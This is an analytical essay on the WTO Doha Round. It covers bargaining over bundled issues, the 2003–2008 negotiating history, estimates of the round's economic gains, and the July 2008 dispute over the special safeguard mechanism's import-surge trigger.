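Bundling can help when some information is hidden. Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023), in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, ran a laboratory experiment in which pairs of people bargained over three items, of which on average only half were worth trading. Some pairs could make offers on any combination of items, while others had to bargain over each one separately. In one version, the players knew the total gain available but not which items it came from. In that version, pairs who could bundle did almost as well as players who knew everything, while those who could not did about as badly as players who knew nothing. Someone who knows the total can ask for the same share of it whichever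 items are included, and the other side then does best by choosing the most valuable combination. Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues (2025), in *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals*, reach a similar result in theory: parties who know the total can reach efficient deals, but never by negotiating every item separately.

This supports bundling, but the Doha negotiators were in a worse position than these players. The talks involved more than 150 governments instead of two people, and Wolfe thinks the overall outcome was too complex for anyone to know in advance.

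Good information does not guarantee agreement either. In the experiment by Bochet and colleagues, players who knew a lot was at stake took more risks, held out longer and disagreed about what split was fair. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, a study of about 265,000 negotiations over used cars, found that hidden information did not fully explain why bargaining fell short of the best possible results.

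A government may also hold out, refusing an acceptable package in the hope of getting a better one. Suppose services are included and s is 0.7, so that X gains 1.2 and Y gains 1.1. Y could demand an s of 1, which would leave X exactly as well off as with no deal. X could demand an s of 1/3, which would do the same to Y. If each expects the other to give in first, time may run out before they agree.

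Hostage-taking is a related tactic, in which a government blocks something it has no objection to so that it can get its way on something else. Y might refuse to sign the services agreement, which it wants, until X accepts a stronger safeguard. The single undertaking makes this easy, which is much of its appeal to small countries. Wolfe argues that the rule lets them get the most out of their veto, because the larger members cannot easily ignore them.

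This becomes a problem when several governments do it at once. With services included and an s of 1/2, X gains 2. If three members each demand a concession that reduces X's gain by 1, X still gains if it grants any one of them but loses if it grants all three. None of the three has much reason to withdraw its demand first.

Promises at home can also eliminate the range of acceptable deals. Suppose that in the original bundle X's trade minister tells farmers that X will never accept an s above 0.70, and Y's minister promises never to accept less than 0.72. Each figure lies inside the range, but no safeguard satisfies both promises. A minister could break the promise, but the gains from a deal are so small that political damage of 0.2 would leave that minister worse off than with no deal. A minister might make such a promise to convince the other side that further concessions are impossible.

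Large packages also take time. Conconi (2018), in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, notes that each extra issue adds to the cost and delay of bargaining, and that the problem grows with the number of countries. Wolfe reports that parts of the farm talks were so technical that most delegates could not follow them, and that even when someone explained the issues, the delegates said they could not explain them to their ministers. The value of a deal can change during these delays. If higher food prices cut X's gain from farm access from 5 to 4.5, the highest s that X can accept in the original bundle falls to about 0.63, and the range disappears.

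Settling the easy issues first leaves negotiators with less to trade later, and Bochet and colleagues warn against it, even though it may look quicker. In their experiment, bargainers tended to start with single items before turning to bundles, and compromises on bundles took the longest to reach.

### The odds of settling 20 issues

Suppose a package has 20 issues, roughly as many as Doha's, and negotiators have a 95% chance of settling each one. If the issues are independent, the chance of settling all of them is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. To have an 80% chance of finishing the package, negotiators would need an almost 99% chance of settling each issue.

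This shows how demanding an all-or-nothing rule can be, but linked issues are not independent. A breakthrough on farm subsidies may lead to agreement on industrial tariffs and services, because governments were holding back concessions on those as bargaining chips. A change of government in a large country may block agreement on several issues at once. If all 20 issues always succeeded or failed together, the whole package would have a 95% chance of success. But success on one issue, such as an early agreement on customs procedures, can also make another harder to settle. In the worst case, each issue fails on a different 5% of occasions, so a package of 20 never succeeds. If each issue has a 95% chance of success, the package's chance can therefore be anywhere from zero to 95%.

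The 95% chance of agreement on each issue also depends on which issues are bundled. X and Y had no chance of agreeing on farm cuts alone or on industrial tariffs alone, so multiplying the two chances gives zero. But bundling the two issues made a deal possible.

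## How the Doha package was assembled, 2001 to 2008

Members reopened talks on agriculture and services, two of the largest subjects in the Doha package, in 2000, before the Doha Round began, because the Uruguay Round agreements required them to. According to *World Trade Organization Negotiations* (Fergusson 2008), a report for the US Congress, the United States and others wanted a broader agenda so that governments could trade concessions across subjects. Between 2001 and 2008, members dropped three subjects from the package, tied the others more closely together and added more and more exceptions.

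### Cancún and the Singapore issues

Before ministers met in Cancún in September 2003, the United States and the EU put forward a joint proposal on farm trade, and the newly formed G20 responded with its own. The proposals differed sharply on how much special treatment developing countries should get.

Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali, known as the Cotton Four, complained that US subsidies encouraged American farmers to grow more cotton, which lowered the world price that millions of West and Central African farmers received. They wanted members to deal with cotton quickly and on its own, and in Cancún the director-general led a separate group on it.

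The conference collapsed on 14 September. Fergusson gives several reasons. The EU had retreated on some of its demands on the Singapore issues, but several developing countries refused to consider any of them. Some delegations only repeated their positions. Critics also blamed the chairman, Mexico's foreign minister Luis Ernesto Derbez, for closing the meeting instead of moving on to subjects where progress was possible. The South Centre's *The WTO's July 2008 Mini-Ministerial* (2008) puts more weight on objections by Brazil and India to the American and European farm text. The two explanations are compatible because the Singapore issues were part of what the EU had asked for in return for opening its farm market.

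### The July 2004 framework

Negotiations stopped for the rest of 2003. In January 2004 Robert Zoellick, the US Trade Representative, suggested to other ministers that they negotiate on trade facilitation, consider further action on government purchasing, and possibly drop investment and competition policy. Talks resumed in March.

On 1 August 2004 the General Council, the WTO's main decision-making body between ministerial conferences, adopted a framework for the rest of the round. The decision, reprinted in the WTO's *Round Texts and related documents* (2009), opened negotiations on trade facilitation by "explicit consensus", as India had required at Doha. It ruled out any work towards negotiations on the other three Singapore issues during the round.

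Removing issues therefore seems to have helped, as Sebenius's theory allows. But the EU also agreed to end its farm export subsidies, as the United States had long wanted, by a date still to be set.

While the framework shortened the agenda, it tied the farm talks more closely together. Members agreed to treat import barriers, domestic subsidies and export subsidies as "an interconnected whole" and to look for the final balance only within the single undertaking. They would cut tariffs from bound rates, with the deepest cuts for the highest tariffs. There were three main exceptions:

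- Every member could make smaller cuts on some "sensitive products".
- Developing countries could also choose "special products" that mattered for food security, livelihoods or rural development.
- Developing countries would get a special safeguard mechanism.

Members also promised to address cotton "ambitiously, expeditiously, and specifically", but within the agriculture negotiations, so the Cotton Four had no separate cotton agreement to sign.

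### Hong Kong and paragraph 24

In November 2005 Pascal Lamy, the WTO's new director-general, announced that ministers would be unable to settle the full modalities at their Hong Kong conference the following month. Their declaration, the WTO's *Doha Work Programme* (2005), recorded what they could agree on. It set 2013 as the end date for farm export subsidies, but members would confirm that date only when they had completed the modalities, for which the deadline was 30 April 2006.

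Rich countries promised to end cotton export subsidies in 2006. Members also aimed to cut other trade-distorting cotton subsidies further and faster than "whatever general formula is agreed", so the size of the cotton cut depended on a general cut they had not yet agreed. In March 2006 the African producers proposed a formula for the additional cut. The South Centre reports that the United States never made a counter-proposal, and that the producers were told to wait until members had settled the general cut.

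Paragraph 24 of the declaration linked farm trade to industrial goods. Ministers told their negotiators to ensure "a comparably high level of ambition" in opening both markets, in a "balanced and proportionate manner" that respected special treatment for developing countries. An earlier draft had "commensurately" instead of "comparably". The Philippine Star's *WTO meet enters last phase with no progress on farm trade talks* (2005) treated that draft as a win for developed countries, since it let them demand industrial tariff cuts in return for farm concessions. But developing countries could also use the paragraph to refuse industrial cuts deeper than the farm cuts on offer.

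Ministers did not say how to compare the two. For industrial tariffs they had chosen a "Swiss formula", which turns an old tariff t into a new tariff of c × t ÷ (c + t). The new tariff is always below the coefficient, c. By July 2008, negotiators were discussing a coefficient of 8 for rich countries and 20 to 25 for developing ones. A coefficient of 20 would lower a developing country's 30% tariff to 12%, a cut of 60%, while a coefficient of 8 would lower a rich country's 5% tariff to about 3.1%, a cut of 38%.

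Developing countries could object that their industrial tariffs would fall by a larger percentage than those of rich countries, despite the promise of "less than full reciprocity", and that rich countries were offering to cut their own farm tariffs by an average of only 54%. The United States and the EU could reply that their industrial tariffs would all end up below 8%, while those of a country using a coefficient of 20 could be more than twice as high. Neither comparison measured how much more exporters could sell, which was their main concern. Ministers had not chosen a measure, so each side could cite paragraph 24 against the other.

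### The 2006 suspension

Members missed the April deadline. In June 2006 Lamy suggested a compromise that became known as "20-20-20":

- The United States would limit its trade-distorting farm subsidies to less than $20 billion a year.
- Rich countries would cut their farm tariffs by at least 54% on average, as the G20 had proposed.
- Developing countries would accept a ceiling of 20% on their industrial tariffs.

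All sides criticised it. In July the leaders of the main industrial countries, meeting in St Petersburg, promised a "concerted effort" to reach agreement within a month. Ministers from the United States, the EU, Japan, Australia, Brazil and India then met in Geneva, and their talks broke down on 23 July.

The EU blamed the United States for not improving its offer on subsidies. The United States replied that neither the EU nor the G20 had offered enough new access to their markets to justify a better offer. It also feared that the exceptions for sensitive and special products, along with the safeguard, would cancel out much of the access already on offer. Members of Congress praised the American negotiators for holding firm.

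Lamy described the negotiation as a triangle of farm tariffs, farm subsidies and industrial tariffs. The United States would not agree to cut subsidies without better access to farm markets, the EU wanted industrial tariff cuts in return for opening its own farm market, and Brazil and India wanted action on farm trade before they cut industrial tariffs. The six ministers could not agree on the two farm issues and never got to discussing industrial goods, according to the WTO's *Talks suspended. 'Today there are only losers.'* (2006).

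On 24 July Lamy announced that he would recommend suspending work in every negotiating group, and the General Council supported this a few days later. The suspension therefore stopped even the talks on customs procedures, which had not caused the breakdown. Cho pointed out in *The WTO Doha Round Negotiation* (2006) that it also kept points members had already agreed on, such as ending export subsidies, from becoming binding. African countries warned that cotton farmers would suffer most, and one delegate complained of being "taken hostage by larger developed countries".

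### Potsdam and the end of fast-track authority

Lamy declared the talks fully under way again in January 2007. In June the United States, the EU, Brazil and India met in Potsdam, Germany, to try to agree on the main terms. The meeting collapsed on 21 June. Brazil and India wanted deeper cuts in rich countries' farm subsidies, the United States and the EU wanted deeper cuts in developing countries' industrial tariffs, and neither pair accepted the other's demand. India also resisted opening its farm market further, as the journalist Paul Blustein noted soon afterwards in Brookings' *Global Trade Talks*.

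At the end of that month, the US president lost fast-track authority, officially called Trade Promotion Authority. Under this law, Congress had to approve or reject a trade agreement without amending it. Without the law, Congress could demand changes after American negotiators had made a deal.

Other governments feared having to "pay twice". Suppose India made its last possible concession on industrial tariffs in return for a limit on American farm subsidies. Congress might then raise the limit or ask for still lower tariffs, and India would have to concede more to get what the United States had already promised. India's safest response was to hold something back, which made the first deal harder to reach. *The Doha Round Impasse* (Evenett 2013) models the loss of authority as an increase in the tariff cuts that developing countries must offer before rich countries can ratify a deal, which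 shrinks the range of possible agreement from the American side.

But the loss of fast-track authority cannot explain the earlier failures, because the president still had it when talks broke down in 2006 and at Potsdam. Some negotiators also hoped that Congress would renew it if they first agreed on good terms. Instead, Congress passed a new farm law in May 2008 that authorised up to $307 billion in spending over five years and continued to support cotton growers.

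### Exceptions and the draft texts

In July 2007 the chairs of the farm and industrial talks, Crawford Falconer of New Zealand and Don Stephenson of Canada, issued draft modalities, which they revised three times before ministers met again a year later. In *Doha Round Schisms*, Bhala describes a "chicken-and-egg problem" over the order of concessions. Developing countries wanted progress on agriculture before committing themselves on industrial goods, while developed countries wanted the reverse. Only about 30 members were active in the services talks.

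Each exception also gave other countries a reason to ask for one. South Africa shares a common external tariff with four smaller neighbours, including Lesotho, which was exempt from cuts as a least-developed country. In October 2007 this customs union asked for all its members to be exempt, since a cut by South Africa alone would break up the common tariff. Brazil and Argentina then made a similar argument, noting that their own customs union included two small economies, Paraguay and Uruguay. The United States and the EU might have made allowances for southern Africa, but refused to do so for Brazil and Argentina.

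Another dispute concerned protected names such as Bordeaux. The EU said it would not accept a farm agreement without a register of such names, but the United States would accept a register only if it was voluntary.

### Farm subsidies: the limit and actual spending

By mid-2008 the central exchange was clear. The United States and the EU would accept lower limits on their farm subsidies and cut their farm tariffs. In return, the larger developing countries would cut their industrial tariffs and, to a lesser extent, their farm tariffs.

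The American offer concerned "overall trade-distorting domestic support". This total covers payments linked to prices or production, including some that earlier limits did not count. It leaves out payments that WTO rules treat as having little or no effect on trade. India's commerce minister, Kamal Nath, said the excluded payments came to $50 billion a year in the United States and called the distinction arbitrary.

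Under existing rules, the United States could spend about $48 billion a year on trade-distorting support. In July 2008 it offered to lower this limit to $15 billion, and then to $14.5 billion, a cut of about 70%. But according to the South Centre, it was spending only $7 to 8 billion, so it could have nearly doubled its payments under the new limit. In June 2008, Nath had said that India would accept a deal if the United States cut its actual subsidies by one dollar.

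Nath had a point about 2008, when crop prices were unusually high. But many American payments rise when prices fall, so a limit of $14.5 billion would have had more effect in other years. Bhala reports that American trade-distorting support averaged $15.9 billion a year from 2002 to 2005 and reached $18.9 billion in 2005, when the limit would have forced a cut of more than $4 billion. The limit offered African cotton growers some protection against a return to heavy subsidies, but no immediate relief.

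### Tariffs: the ceiling and the duty charged

Tariff cuts had the same weakness in countries like India, whose bound tariffs were far above the duties they charged. The draft formula would have lowered a developing country's bound farm tariff of 100% to 57.3%, so a country that charged 40% could have kept that duty.

*Doha Negotiations on Agriculture and Future of the WTO Multilateral Trade System* (Matthews, 2013) reports estimates of how the draft would change average farm tariffs. The table shows these estimates with and without the exceptions.

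| Average farm tariff | Before | Formula alone | Formula with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich countries, bound | 31.9% | 13.5% | 20.2% |
| Rich countries, applied | 15.0% | 7.5% | 11.0% |
| Developing countries, bound | 53.9% | 33.0% | 45.4% |
| Developing countries, applied | 13.4% | 11.5% | 13.3% |

*The developing-country rows leave out the least-developed countries, which did not have to make any cuts.*

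With the exceptions, developing countries would have lowered the farm tariffs they actually charged by only a tenth of a percentage point. Their industrial tariffs would have fallen more, from an average of 6.1% to 5.3%, according to figures from the WTO's *Workshop on Recent Analyses of the Doha Round* (2010). In services, even the best offers would have allowed restrictions about twice as tight as those already in place.

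Governments tended to judge their own offers by how much they lowered the legal limit, and other governments' offers by how much they changed actual practice. The United States presented its offer as a cut from its $48 billion limit, but wanted developing countries to reduce their bound tariffs below the rates they actually charged. India objected, while demanding that the United States cut its actual spending. Evenett argues that the problem grew as countries lowered their applied tariffs on their own initiative. Exporters already benefited from those reductions, so they had less reason to lobby for a deal that only lowered the limits.

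Lower ceilings have some value as insurance because they limit how far governments can raise tariffs in a crisis. At the WTO workshop, David Laborde of the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) estimated that the Doha package would increase world trade by 1.9% in normal conditions, and that trade would fall by 9.9% if there was no deal and every country raised its tariffs to the existing ceilings. In such a tariff war, he valued the insurance at $108 billion to $180 billion in world income, two to three times the package's value in normal times. But this benefit depends on a tariff war that may never happen, so a minister would find it hard to use it to win over farmers facing more competition.

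### How much the round was worth

Economists at the University of Michigan, the World Bank, the French research institute CEPII, the Peterson Institute and IFPRI estimated the round's economic gains. Most used general equilibrium models, which simulate how prices, production and trade across the whole economy adjust to new tariffs. The Peterson Institute used a partial equilibrium model, which estimates the effect on each product separately.

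| Study | Model | What it assumed | World gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2002 | general equilibrium | all barriers cut by a third, including in services | $574 billion |
| World Bank, 2006 | general equilibrium (LINKAGE) | a likely Doha deal, without exceptions | under $100 billion |
| CEPII, 2009 | general equilibrium | the 2008 drafts, with exceptions | $57 billion |
| Peterson Institute, 2010 | partial equilibrium | the 2008 drafts, for the 22 largest members | $63 billion |
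| IFPRI, 2010 | general equilibrium (MIRAGE) | the 2008 drafts | $69 billion |
| World Bank, 2010 | general equilibrium | the 2008 drafts, with exceptions and detailed tariff data | $121 billion |

Matthews gives two main reasons why the estimates fell after the early years of the round. Better data showed that applied tariffs were already lower than economists had assumed, partly because China had cut its tariffs to join the WTO. Economists also began to model the actual drafts, with their exceptions, instead of large hypothetical cuts. In the 2010 World Bank study, the exceptions reduced the estimated gain from $202 billion to $121 billion.

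The later estimates still differ by a factor of two, partly because the models rest on different assumptions about how easily buyers switch to imports and farmers change crops. Yet even a gain of about $70 billion was less than 0.1% of world output. The table's estimates for the 2008 drafts leave out services and trade facilitation. The Peterson Institute thought ambitious reforms in these areas and further tariff cuts in some industries could add more than $200 billion, but critics called such figures speculative because they depended on much more than negotiators were likely to agree to.

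The gains were also uneven. Of the $121 billion the World Bank estimated, $31 billion would go to developing countries. The Peterson Institute estimated that the farm and industrial tariff cuts would bring the EU about $16 billion, China nearly $10 billion, the United States about $9 billion and India only $1.1 billion. India mainly hoped for gains in services, where it wanted easier entry abroad for its skilled workers. It stood to gain so little from the tariff cuts that an Indian minister had little reason to take a political risk over farm imports.

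The South Centre cites a 2005 World Bank study which found that Bangladesh and many African countries were likely to face losses. It also cites a 2006 study by Sandra Polaski for the Carnegie Endowment, which found that most African countries would lose from freer trade in manufactured goods. One reason is that general tariff cuts would erode African countries' special access to the European market, as many of their governments feared. Countries that import much of their food could also pay more for it once rich countries cut their subsidies.

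These losses may be somewhat overstated. Yvan Decreux, who co-wrote the CEPII study, noted that Africa's trade had been shifting towards Asia, which made its special access to Europe less important than the model assumed. He also found that trade facilitation could double the round's overall gains and benefit Africa especially. African governments therefore had most to gain from simpler customs procedures and lower cotton subsidies. They would have to wait for both until the largest economies settled their disputes over farm and industrial goods, unless every member accepted an early agreement.

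## The special safeguard mechanism and the dispute over its trigger

WTO members had agreed to create the special safeguard mechanism (SSM), a temporary farm tariff, long before the July 2008 talks broke down over it. According to a WTO reference paper, the Hong Kong declaration allowed either a rise in import volume or a fall in price to trigger the SSM. Members disagreed about how large an import surge had to be before a government could raise a tariff above the limit it had accepted in the Uruguay Round.

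Wolfe (2009), in *The special safeguard fiasco in the WTO*, traces the special safeguard mechanism to proposals in the late 1990s for a "Development Box" of special farm rules for poorer countries. By July 2008 negotiators still had not agreed on what the safeguard was for. This made it hard to agree on numbers, because a tool for rare emergencies needs a much higher trigger than one for routinely protecting poor farmers.

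### How the safeguard would have worked

Crawford Falconer, the chair of the farm talks, set out the rules in a draft that the WTO (2008) circulated on 10 July. In principle, they covered every farm product. They included one safeguard for volume and another for price, and a government could not use both on the same product at once.

To use the volume safeguard, a government would calculate its base imports, meaning its average annual imports over the preceding three years. The extra duty it could charge would depend on how far the current year's imports exceeded that average.

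| Imports compared with base imports | Largest extra duty |
|---|---|
| Up to 110% | none |
| Over 110%, up to 115% | 25 percentage points, or 25% of the bound tariff |
| Over 115%, up to 135% | 40 percentage points, or 40% of the bound tariff |
| Over 135% | 50 percentage points, or 50% of the bound tariff |

*In each row, the higher of the two figures applies.*

The South Centre's *Controversial Points in the Discussion on Special Safeguard Mechanism (SSM)* (2008) explains that the bound tariff in this table is the new, lower one that would result from the Doha cuts. If that tariff is below 100%, the figure in percentage points is always the higher one.

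The government could add the extra duty to its applied tariff for up to 12 months, or usually up to six for seasonal produce. After two periods in a row, it could not apply the duty to that product for the next two. It also could not impose the duty if imports were negligible compared with domestic production and consumption. Imports under free trade agreements would not count towards the trigger. They would be exempt from the duty, as would goods already on their way.

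The price safeguard applied to individual shipments. Its trigger was 85% of the average import price over the preceding three years, and the extra duty could cover up to 85% of the gap between the trigger and the shipment's price. If rice imports had averaged $400 a tonne, the trigger would have been $340, and a shipment priced at $300 a tonne could have faced an extra duty of up to $34 a tonne, about a third of the $100 drop from the average. The South Centre's *Comparing the Special Safeguard Provision (SSG) and the Special Safeguard Mechanism (SSM)* (2009) argues that the exemption for goods already in transit, which a later draft kept, made a safeguard for individual shipments unusable.

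Under both safeguards, with some exceptions, the applied tariff plus the extra duty could not exceed the pre-Doha bound tariff. If the Doha cuts lowered a bound tariff from 40% to 25%, a government could use the safeguard to raise the tariff back to 40% but no higher. If a product was exempt from the cuts and the government already charged the full bound tariff, the safeguard would not allow any extra duty.

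### The terms on offer in July 2008

Ministers argued mainly about the exceptions to this ceiling. Under Falconer's draft, the least-developed countries could exceed it by 40 percentage points. Small economies could exceed it by 20 points on 10 to 15% of their tariff lines, the entries in a country's list of tariffs. Other developing countries, including India and Indonesia, could exceed it by 15 points on only two to six products at a time, and not for two periods in a row. Falconer put the terms for small economies and other developing countries in square brackets because members had not agreed on them.

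On 25 July Lamy proposed new terms, which the South Centre reprints. A government could exceed the ceiling only when imports passed 140% of the base, and then by at most 15 percentage points or 15% of the bound tariff, whichever was higher. Prices normally had to be falling as well, and the government could exceed the ceiling on at most 2.5% of its tariff lines in any year.

On 27 July four groups representing about a hundred countries (the G33, the African Group, the African, Caribbean and Pacific group, and the small economies) replied with their own numbers. *100 developing countries in show of strength on SP, SSM* (Raja 2008) reports that their statement kept the draft's triggers, so governments could exceed the ceiling once imports passed 110% of the base. The groups called their numbers the limit of their flexibility. The G33 had already made a concession, since its option in the May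 draft started at 105%, according to Third World Network's *Analysis of the SSM Text*.

| Terms for exceeding the pre-Doha bound tariff | Falconer, 10 July | Lamy, 25 July | The four groups, 27 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports must pass | 110% of base | 140% of base | 110% of base |
| Prices must be falling | no | normally yes | no |
| Most developing countries | 15 points, on 2 to 6 products | 15 points, on 2.5% of lines | 30 points, on 7% of lines |
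| Small economies | 20 points, on 10 to 15% of lines | no separate figure | 75 points, on 30% of lines |
| Least-developed countries | 40 points, no limit on lines | no separate figure | 100 points, no limit on lines |

*The first two rows concern the volume safeguard. Each limit in points also has a version as a percentage of the bound tariff, and the higher one applies.*

The four groups also wanted a stronger price safeguard, with a trigger at 90% of the average price and a duty that covered the whole gap. In the rice example, the extra duty on the $300 shipment would rise from $34 to $60. They asked to drop the exclusion for negligible imports and the limit of two periods in a row.

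Suppose a developing country has base imports of 100,000 tonnes of rice and a pre-Doha bound tariff of 40%. The Doha cuts lower this to 25%, and the country charges the full 25%. If imports reach 135,000 tonnes, Lamy's terms cap its tariff at the old bound rate of 40%. If they reach 145,000 tonnes, it can charge up to 55%, provided prices are falling and it has not used up its 2.5% of tariff lines.

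| Imports (tonnes) | Falconer's draft | Lamy's terms | The four groups' terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108,000 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 112,000 | 40%, or 50% for a few products | 40% | 50% |
| 135,000 | 40%, or 55% for a few products | 40% | 65% |
| 145,000 | 40%, or 55% for a few products | 55% | 70% |

*The figures show the highest total tariff allowed. Those above 40% also depend on the limits on products or tariff lines, and under Lamy's terms on falling prices.*

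Lamy's terms were therefore stricter than Falconer's draft for moderate surges, but not clearly stricter about how many products a country could cover, because one "product" in the draft could include several tariff lines. For a country with 700 farm tariff lines, Lamy's 2.5% is about 17 lines, while the draft's two to six products could have covered from 8 to 48.

Falconer proposed a compromise in December 2008. Once imports passed 120% of the base, it would let governments exceed the old bound rate by 8 percentage points or a third of the bound tariff. Above 140%, they could add 12 points or half the bound tariff. In the WTO's *Revised Draft Modalities for Agriculture Special Safeguard Mechanism* (2008), Falconer reported real progress but no agreement on key points.

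### The safeguard that rich countries already had

The Uruguay Round created an earlier safeguard, the special agricultural safeguard (SSG). Countries that replaced import quotas and similar barriers with tariffs could reserve the right to use it on the products concerned. Most developing countries did not qualify because they had removed such barriers earlier or had never converted them into tariffs. According to the South Centre, 16 developed and 22 developing countries had access to it. The EU could use it on 31% of its farm tariff lines, Switzerland on 59%, Norway on 49%, Japan on 12% and the United States on 9%.

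The SSG's volume trigger depends on imports' share of the domestic market. It is 105% of average imports if that share is above 30%, 110% if it is between 10% and 30%, and 125% if it is below 10%. The government then adds the latest change in domestic consumption. If average imports are 100,000 tonnes, or 20% of the market, and consumption has just grown by 10,000 tonnes, the trigger is 120,000 tonnes. The consumption adjustment, which the SSM lacked, makes growing demand alone less likely to set off the safeguard.

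Under the special agricultural safeguard (SSG), once imports pass the trigger, a government can raise the duty by a third, even if this takes it above the bound rate. The EU's bound tariffs on imports outside its quotas averaged 97%, so a typical tariff could reach about 130%. Governments can use the SSG's volume trigger even if prices have not fallen, and there is no yearly limit on how many eligible products they can apply it to. The EU used the SSG on 61 tariff lines in 1996, and the United States used it on 80 in 1998.

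Developing countries asked why they should accept stricter rules than rich ones. Their complaint was fair, but the SSM would have been more generous in some respects than the SSG, the safeguard rich countries already had. It would have covered all farm products and allowed larger duties for severe surges, at least when the resulting tariff stayed below the old bound rate. Lamy's package would also have phased out the rich countries' SSG within seven years.

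The SSG's record also worried critics of the new safeguard. In *A special safeguard mechanism for agricultural imports and the management of reform*, Finger (2009) concluded that the SSG had worked as a general loosening of tariff limits instead of an occasional response to unusual events. In the IMF article *Special agricultural safeguards*, Hallaert called such safeguards protectionist and urged caution in designing the new one. But developing countries had used the SSG much less. The South Centre found that only 6 of the 22 with access had ever invoked it, partly because of a lack of data and the complexity of the procedure. The SSM's supporters could argue that governments with the right to raise tariffs would not always use it.

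### The importers' case

Farming employs at most 3% of workers in rich countries but as many as 70% in some developing ones. When prices fall, rich governments can subsidize their farmers. Most poor governments cannot afford to, so tariffs are their main way to respond quickly. WTO members can use a general safeguard on any product, but they must first show serious injury to domestic producers. By contrast, a government can use the SSG as soon as imports or prices pass the trigger, according to the WTO's training slides, *Agreement on Agriculture*. The G33 wanted the same speed because a poor farmer who has lost a season's income may not be able to wait for an investigation.

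The right to exceed the old bound rate mattered most to countries whose bound tariffs were already low. The Indian Institute of Foreign Trade (IIFT) notes that a country has little room to respond to a surge when its bound and applied tariffs are close together. The South Centre gives the example of poultry in Côte d'Ivoire, where Doha would cut the tariff from 4% to 3%. In a severe surge, the draft's tiers would add 50 points, for a total of 53%. But the ceiling for small economies would limit the tariff to 24%, and without the special exception for those economies the limit would be 4%. Under the four groups' terms, Côte d'Ivoire could charge the full 53%.

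India needed this right less often because its bound farm tariffs were generally far above the duties it charged. The issue mattered to India mainly for products where that gap was small.

Importing countries objected to each of Lamy's conditions. The South Centre argues that a 140% trigger would come too late for subsistence farmers. It cites research for the charity ActionAid on rice in Nepal, which concluded that an import surge of 7 to 8% could wipe out local economies. One case study is weak evidence for a worldwide trigger, but farmers with no savings would plausibly suffer long before imports had risen by 40%.

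The objection to the price check is better supported. Imports can surge without becoming cheaper, for example when a financial crisis in one country leads exporters to redirect their goods to another. According to the South Centre, a study of 56 countries from 2004 to 2007 found that 85% of volume surges occurred without a fall in import prices. World food prices were rising in those years, so the share would probably be lower in normal times. Lamy's text also did not specify whether import prices or domestic prices had to fall. Even so, the check would have disqualified many surges, and it was hard to reconcile with the ministers' promise in Hong Kong that either trigger would be enough.

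Importing countries also feared having to choose which farmers to protect. Third World Network, an advocacy group, reported that one country's imports of 11 products in 1998 and 15 products in 1999 had exceeded their three-year averages by 30%. With a limit of two to six products, that government would have had to leave most of these products without the higher duty.

### The exporters' case

Exporting countries had made concessions in the Uruguay Round in return for other members' bound tariffs, so they saw a right to exceed those tariffs as going back on that agreement. The United States was especially concerned that some farm tariffs in India and China would end up higher than before the Doha Round.

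Many of the objections came from developing countries. Argentina, Paraguay and Uruguay, which depended on farm exports, wanted high triggers and small duties. The Mail & Guardian's *Split over WTO farm protection* (2008) described poorer countries as divided between food importers and exporters. A safeguard against rice imports could protect a poor farmer in Indonesia at the expense of another in Thailand or Vietnam.

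Exporters also feared that normal trade growth would set off the safeguard. The base is the average of the preceding three years' imports, so it always lags behind when trade is growing. If imports grow by a steady 5% a year, each year's imports are about 110.2% of the base, just enough to pass the 110% trigger. Growth of 7.4% a year would pass the 115% trigger, and growth of about 19% a year would pass Lamy's 140% trigger.

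Five per cent growth is unremarkable for a country with a rising population and rising incomes. Falconer's draft would have limited the problem by requiring a government that had imposed extra duties for two periods to stop for the next two. The four groups wanted to remove that limit.

Imports that return to normal after a bad year can also look like a surge. If a country imports 100,000 tonnes of wheat one year, 60,000 the next and 80,000 the year after, its base is the average, 80,000. Imports of 100,000 tonnes in the fourth year would then be 125% of the base, although they would be no higher than in the first year.

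The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) counted import surges in 23 food groups across 102 developing countries from 1982 to 2003. It found 7,132 cases in which imports exceeded their three-year average by 30%, and 12,167 by the SSG's volume test, according to the South Centre. There were at most about 51,600 chances for a surge over those 22 years, so imports passed the 30% mark at least 14% of the time and the SSG's trigger at least 24%. The South Centre takes this as evidence that poor countries often need protection. Exporters could equally conclude that a low trigger would make extra duties routine.

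In 2008, negotiators discussed excluding "normal" trade growth, so that a government could exceed its old bound rate only if imports rose faster than normal. Importing countries distrusted this idea, arguing that past growth already included surges caused by foreign subsidies and by tariff cuts that the World Bank and IMF had required. Some also wanted to grow more of their own food after the price rises of 2008, and did not accept that imports should keep growing with the population.

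### Would it have helped farmers?

Most of the economic studies appeared after the July meeting. In *Potential Implications of a Special Safeguard Mechanism in the World Trade Organization*, Hertel, Martin and Leister (2010) simulated the world wheat market many times with random changes in conditions such as harvests. They found that the volume safeguard would reduce imports, raise domestic prices and increase average production in the countries that used it. Wheat farmers would therefore gain on average, at the expense of wheat buyers.

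But the volume safeguard would also make domestic prices less stable. Countries often import more after a poor harvest, when food is already scarce and expensive. An extra duty at that point pushes prices up further, and farmers with little to sell gain least. This is the best argument for Lamy's price check, which would normally have prevented a government from exceeding its old bound rate in such a year.

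Hertel and colleagues found that the price safeguard would discriminate against lower-priced exporters and make producers' prices less stable. In Wallheimer's university news article, *Trade safeguards would hurt, not help, developing countries*, Hertel explains that many developing countries' exports already sell below the world average price, so a modest fall in world prices is enough to trigger the duty. The price safeguard might also have been used more often than the volume safeguard, since Leister's doctoral thesis, *Potential implications of the World Trade Organization special safeguard mechanism in agriculture*, found that past cereal shipments over two decades would have met the price trigger more often than the volume trigger. Ministers in Geneva nevertheless concentrated on the volume trigger.

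Ivanic and Martin (2011) used household-level data from a range of developing countries and estimated that the volume safeguard would push 24 million more people into poverty. Many poor households, including some that farm, buy more food than they sell, so higher prices hurt them.

These studies show what would happen if governments used the safeguard whenever the rules allowed. Actual use could be much lower, as it was among the developing countries with access to the SSG, and a government might choose not to use it after a bad harvest. The figure of 24 million is therefore better not read as a forecast. The studies still undermine the claim that a low volume trigger would reliably protect the poor.

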